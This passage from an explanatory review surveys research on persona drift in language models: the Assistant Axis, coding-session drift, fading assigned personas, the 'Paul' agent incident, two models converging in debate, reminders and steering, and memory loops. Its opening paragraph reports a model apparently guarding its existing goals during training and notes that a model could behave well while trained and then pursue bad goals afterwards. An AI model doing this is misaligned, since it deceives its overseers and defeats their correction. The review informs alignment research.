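Kiecolt and Mabry's students were deliberately trying to become different, whereas GLM-5.3 seemed to be trying to keep its existing goals, which it appeared to believe its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them by behaving well during training, then pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, since a model that had protected bad goals might seem well behaved by the end.

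## Does a long conversation or deployment reorder a model's personas?

Unlike fine-tuning, a conversation changes only a model's context, not its weights. On each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and any standing instructions, then writes a reply. The text of earlier turns is therefore the only way a conversation can affect which persona appears.

That text could still act a little like a new set of relationships. Someone who confides in a model every evening treats it as a friend, while someone who sends it bug reports treats it as a programmer. If this affects the model the way new teammates affect a student, the matching persona should be stronger after a hundred messages than after ten, and it should still appear more readily after the user changes the subject.

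### Distance from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured persona drift, a model's movement away from its trained or assigned persona during a conversation. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internal activity anyone can inspect.

They first told each model to play 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts. Each role had five versions of its instructions and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model picked out the answers that fully took on the role, and the researchers averaged the internal activity behind them. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

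$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{h}_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activity for the default persona, $\bar{h}_k$ is the average for role $k$, and $K$ is the number of roles with enough usable answers. The position of any later answer, with activity $h$, is

$$z = \frac{h \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert}.$$

A high $z$ means the model is close to its usual Assistant persona. The axis is similar to the direction along which the 275 roles differed most, so it isn't an arbitrary choice. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant end also changed its behaviour. For example, Qwen normally said it was a language model when told to act as an economist, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

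The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which persona it has moved toward. Qwen was about equally far from the Assistant when it played an angel and when it played a demon, though it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved most when users asked them to reflect on their own workings, asked what their experience was like, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress.

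Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position. In one conversation, the opening message told Qwen to play a dealer in inside information. Questions about the dealer's background kept it in character, but after several ordinary requests for explanations it was back in the Assistant's usual range. In the students' first semester, by contrast, salience at one wave was the best predictor of salience at the next.

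The statistics don't fully settle how much earlier messages matter. The latest message explained only about 10% of the *change* in position since the previous answer. If successive messages were unrelated and only the latest one mattered, it should have explained 27% to 39% of the change, about half the share it explained of the position itself. The lower figure suggests that successive messages were alike, as they would be in a therapy conversation. In that case, some of the latest message's apparent effect may come from earlier ones. A better test would predict each position from both the latest message and the previous position, just as the student panel studies account for earlier salience.

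The contrast with people is also weaker than it looks, because the axis measures single answers. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, point out that most variation in trait-related behaviour is within each person, from one situation to the next. A student may act as an athlete at practice and as a daughter on the phone an hour later. Her salience score averages over such situations. A comparable test for a model would be to hold a long conversation with it and then ask about something else.

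### Unrelated questions in the middle of real work

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did almost exactly this in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long sessions of people working with AI coding agents, most of which were on software. At several points in each session, they made a copy, asked it to set the work aside, and asked it an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the questions could not affect the original session.

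A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. In a fresh conversation, a model typically says it has no personal preferences, which scores 3. After hours of coding, it might choose Python and explain why, which scores 0. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text of the same length, minus the average score after the real session.

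In the main comparison of 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.3 points. The table shows how soon the gap appeared in four Claude models. A step is a single action by the agent, such as reading a file.

| Steps into the session | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
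| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures could be off by about 0.4 in either direction, but it is fairly clear that the effect lasts as long as the session does and doesn't build up. Three of the models changed within 25 steps and then hardly changed over the next 1,475. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. It also remained after compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary.

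The particular history made little difference either. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the session or replaced it with someone else's, the gap changed by less than 0.02 points on average. If an afternoon with any sports team changed a student's identities as much as a year with her own, Stryker's explanation would be hard to defend, because it relies on ties that she would lose by leaving her team. The coding sessions seem to work more like a setting that brings out a certain manner in anyone who enters it.

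The Assistant may still have ranked first, even in the models that changed most. Questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of only 0.09 in the models examined most closely. The models changed mostly in how freely they expressed opinions and preferences. Identity theorists would probably say that the meaning of the Assistant identity changed while its salience stayed about the same.

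The size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain. When five judge models scored answers from across the 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 depending on the judge. Their scores were more consistent about which models drifted more than others. The 23-model comparison also used a session that a Claude model had produced, so models from other companies may have been picking up Claude's manner.

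The effect varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added three recent models and found gaps of 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Opus 5 drifted more than any of the older models. Users would probably notice the effect in Opus 5 but might never notice it in GPT-6.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed close to the Assistant while coding. But Lu and colleagues measured their models during the coding, while Ding and colleagues asked theirs personal questions afterwards. The two methods may also measure different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis, its scores on the personal questions didn't recover.

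### Assigned personas fade

Many developers give a model a persona, such as a tutor or a film character, usually in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how well such personas last. They assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash.

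Each character went through conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers stopped each conversation at ten points and gave the model the same test questions each time.

The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster in the practical kind. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved from the character's traits towards those of the same model with no character assigned. By the last round, there were also 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's ordinary ones. Even the longest conversation took up less than three quarters of the text the model could read at once, so the models hadn't run out of room for the instructions.

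This effect does build up over a conversation, but it looks more like an identity losing its support than a new one growing. The model falls back on the default Assistant, which training had already established. In the practical conversations, it has plenty of occasions to be helpful and hardly any to be Lestat, a little like a student at a college where nobody asks about her running.

The interviews are harder to explain with this analogy. The user addressed the model as Lestat for a hundred rounds, which should sustain an identity in a person, but the persona still faded, though more slowly. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that as the conversation grows, the character description makes up a shrinking share of the model's input, and the model reverts to the behavior it learned in training.

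*Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests why the Assistant returns so easily. Using sparse autoencoders, the study found that four role-play personas kept a large part of the activity associated with the Assistant. The Assistant may therefore stay partly active while a model plays a character. This shared activity was missing when the same model wrote a story.

Larger models lost their characters too, but more slowly than smaller ones. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models also lose their characters when they simulate students.

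### The persona in the system prompt

The system prompt stayed in place throughout those conversations. An accident in February 2026 made it possible to study what happens when the prompt is lost. "Paul", an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, ran continuously and talked to its user on the chat service Discord. During the accident, Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and denying that it could send Discord messages.

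In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the failure to the software, which supplied Paul's description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history, with all of Paul's earlier messages, was still there. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the persona had been weakened by too many "heartbeats", automated messages that regularly prompted the agent to check for tasks. But when he kept the description in the system prompt, he saw no failures in 46 tests, including an exact replay of the incident.

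He then varied the system prompt and the number of heartbeats separately. A failure could mean speaking of Paul as someone else, denying access to the chat, or answering a person with the code meant for heartbeats.

| Heartbeats before the user's message | Failures without Paul's description | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
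| 15 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

One heartbeat was enough, and fifteen did no more damage than one. Restoring the description brought Paul back every time Fraile Navarro tried it.

A recent conversation could also support the persona for a while. In 20 sessions without the description, the agent never treated Paul as somebody else on the turn right after a conversation with a person that was rich in details about Paul. So a persona seems to need either a place in the system prompt or a recent exchange that calls for it, and old messages are a weak substitute. Similarly, a student may remember every race she ran at school and still not think to call herself a runner.

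However, removing Paul's description left more than 27,000 characters of other instructions from the underlying coding program in the system prompt, and these still supported a competing persona. The effect might be smaller if the system prompt were empty. The study also covers only one model and one piece of software.

A developer who watched only for strange behaviour would have missed some of the failures. In 17 of the 18 sessions where the agent seemed to recover after the user contradicted it, it put Claude first when asked who was speaking. In another test, where the user avoided the name Paul, all ten agents replied normally but then said that they were Claude.

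### Two models in conversation

Most of this evidence comes from conversations with real or simulated people. A persona is more likely to build up when two models talk to each other, because each can reinforce the other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols in about 90% or more of their conversations.

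In their own experiment, pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation started much like any other and gradually settled into a style typical of that model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, tended to comment on the conversation itself.

When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's style. Ko and Geiping measured the pull on model A like this:

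$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

$s_A$, $m_A$ and $s_B$ are lists of numbers that each summarise the wording of a final message. $s_A$ comes from model A after a debate with its own copy, $m_A$ from A after a debate with model B, and $s_B$ from B after a debate with its own copy. $\alpha_A$ measures how far A moved towards B's style, where 0 means not at all and 1 means the whole distance. It averaged 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku, so some models are much easier to influence than others.

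This is the nearest thing in the research on models to the influence of a new friend. It can also fit with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most. Suppose each model responds only to the latest message and replies in the same manner, but 5% more strongly. After 20 messages, that manner is $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, times as strong as at the start. Neither model has changed permanently, and either would presumably go back to normal if a person interrupted to ask for a recipe, though Ko and Geiping didn't test this.

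### Can reminders or training hold a persona in place?

If a persona fades because its description gets lost in a long conversation, repeating the description should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Judges scored how strongly the symptoms came across, from 0 to 54.

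| What the researchers added | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A short reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instructions about particular behaviours, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without intervention, the persona lost most of its symptoms in 28 turns, so personas can fade in newer models too. No method stopped the fading completely. Giving the general reminders only when the persona had drifted worked no better overall than giving them on a fixed schedule.

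In the most successful method, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and wrote a correction. This is much like the loop in Burke's identity control theory, with the student's early behaviour as the standard. The 87% probably overstates the method's success, because the model that wrote the corrections could see the scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success, and it tailored its corrections to them.

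The general reminders also wore off quickly. When Leins and colleagues repeated the full description on a schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points across intervals that included a repetition and fell by 5.2 across those that didn't. (The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the second group includes the steep drop at the beginning.)

Restoring the default Assistant takes much less effort. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange into coding sessions to remind the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and show it how to answer briefly. The average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3 and stayed high about 100 messages later. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the reminder nearly states the answer to a question about favourite languages. Exchanges in the same format about unrelated topics, such as unit conversions, produced between a quarter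 and a half of the improvement. Even so, it makes sense that the default would need less upkeep than a simulated student, because training supports it in every conversation.

The reminder worked slightly better as a message from the user than as part of the system prompt. This is consistent with the case of Paul, even though his place in the system prompt was so important. His description had disappeared from the system prompt, and his old messages didn't replace it. A new message describing Paul might have worked well too, as the conversation rich in details about him did.

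Developers can also adjust the model's internal activity directly. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrected the model's activity whenever it fell below that minimum. In tests where instructions pushed the model into harmful characters, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without making the model noticeably less capable.

Another option is to train the persona into the weights. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions to make each simulated speaker sound like a particular participant. They measured how often a classifier accepted the simulated lines as that person's own. The table compares the versions of each model that used labels for speakers' actions, such as proposing a motion.

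| | Lines accepted, persona from instructions only | Lines accepted, fine-tuned persona | Change from start to end, instructions only | Change from start to end, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 53% | 2 points | 14 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 59% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36% | 61% | 7 points | 9 points |

The last two columns give the size of the change but not its direction. Fine-tuning made the personas much more convincing, but no steadier over a meeting. However, this is a weak test of long conversations because the models received only about the last 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) of the meeting at any time, so a persona couldn't get lost in a long history. Merrill and Srivastava also kept a description of each speaker in the instructions, even for the fine-tuned models.

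Training models specifically for consistency may work better. Leins and colleagues mention earlier work that reduced inconsistency by more than 55% by rewarding models for staying in character over many turns.

### From one conversation to a whole deployment

A new conversation normally starts without the text of earlier ones, so any effect they had on the model's persona is gone. If someone talked to a model as a friend for a hundred evenings, it would start the next conversation as ready to be the Assistant as it was on the first evening. Changes therefore don't build up across conversations as they can for a student over months at college.

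Stored memory can let one conversation influence which persona appears in the next. Many agents now save notes about the user and earlier events, and the software adds some of them to the context of later conversations. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that people talk to aloud, divides this process into writing a note, retrieving it, and updating it when something new comes up. Each step could favour one persona over another. If the software saves "enjoys being teased" after a playful evening, the next conversation may start out playful and produce more notes of the same kind. This loop would be fairly similar to the one Stryker describes between ties and salience.

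The survey also warns that when software condenses old notes, it can drop the record of who said something, when they said it, and whether anyone later corrected it. A joke made in March could then be recorded as a fact about the agent by June.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes agents whose identity, memory and code are all stored outside the model. Such an agent can switch to a different model and continue its unfinished work. Its persona would then depend on the stored files at least as much as on any model's weights. Paul's failure suggests that, besides keeping the files, the software has to give the model the persona's description on every turn.

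Harry and Feng distinguish simulated people with a growing memory from those whose situation selects an identity, such as parent or employee. They argue that memory alone records what has happened to someone but doesn't determine which identity the present situation calls for. Stryker's theory needs both memory and situational selection, because relationships build up over years and salience shows in what a person does at a given moment. In Harry and Feng's tests, letting the situation select the identity made the simulated people vary more like real people, but it didn't reproduce how particular individuals respond to particular situations.

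None of these works measures whether months of stored memory make one persona more likely to appear than another. Researchers could test this by adapting Ding and colleagues' method, giving copies of one model the notes from a long friendship, the notes from a long coding project, or no notes at all, then asking each copy the same unrelated questions. Giving another copy a stranger's notes of the same kind would show whether the particular relationship matters.

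Retraining is the only one of these routes that changes the weights. If a developer trains a model on conversations from its deployment, a persona that appeared only in certain contexts could become more likely everywhere, much as narrow harmful training can lead to emergent misalignment. The formula from Beam's developers suggests that this depends on how often a behaviour appears and its advantage in reward. If a warm, opinionated persona appears in 10% of long conversations and users rate those conversations more highly, training on the ratings should make it more common, and the next round of training would then start from a higher share. Drift that disappears at the end of each conversation could therefore still lead to a lasting change in the model.
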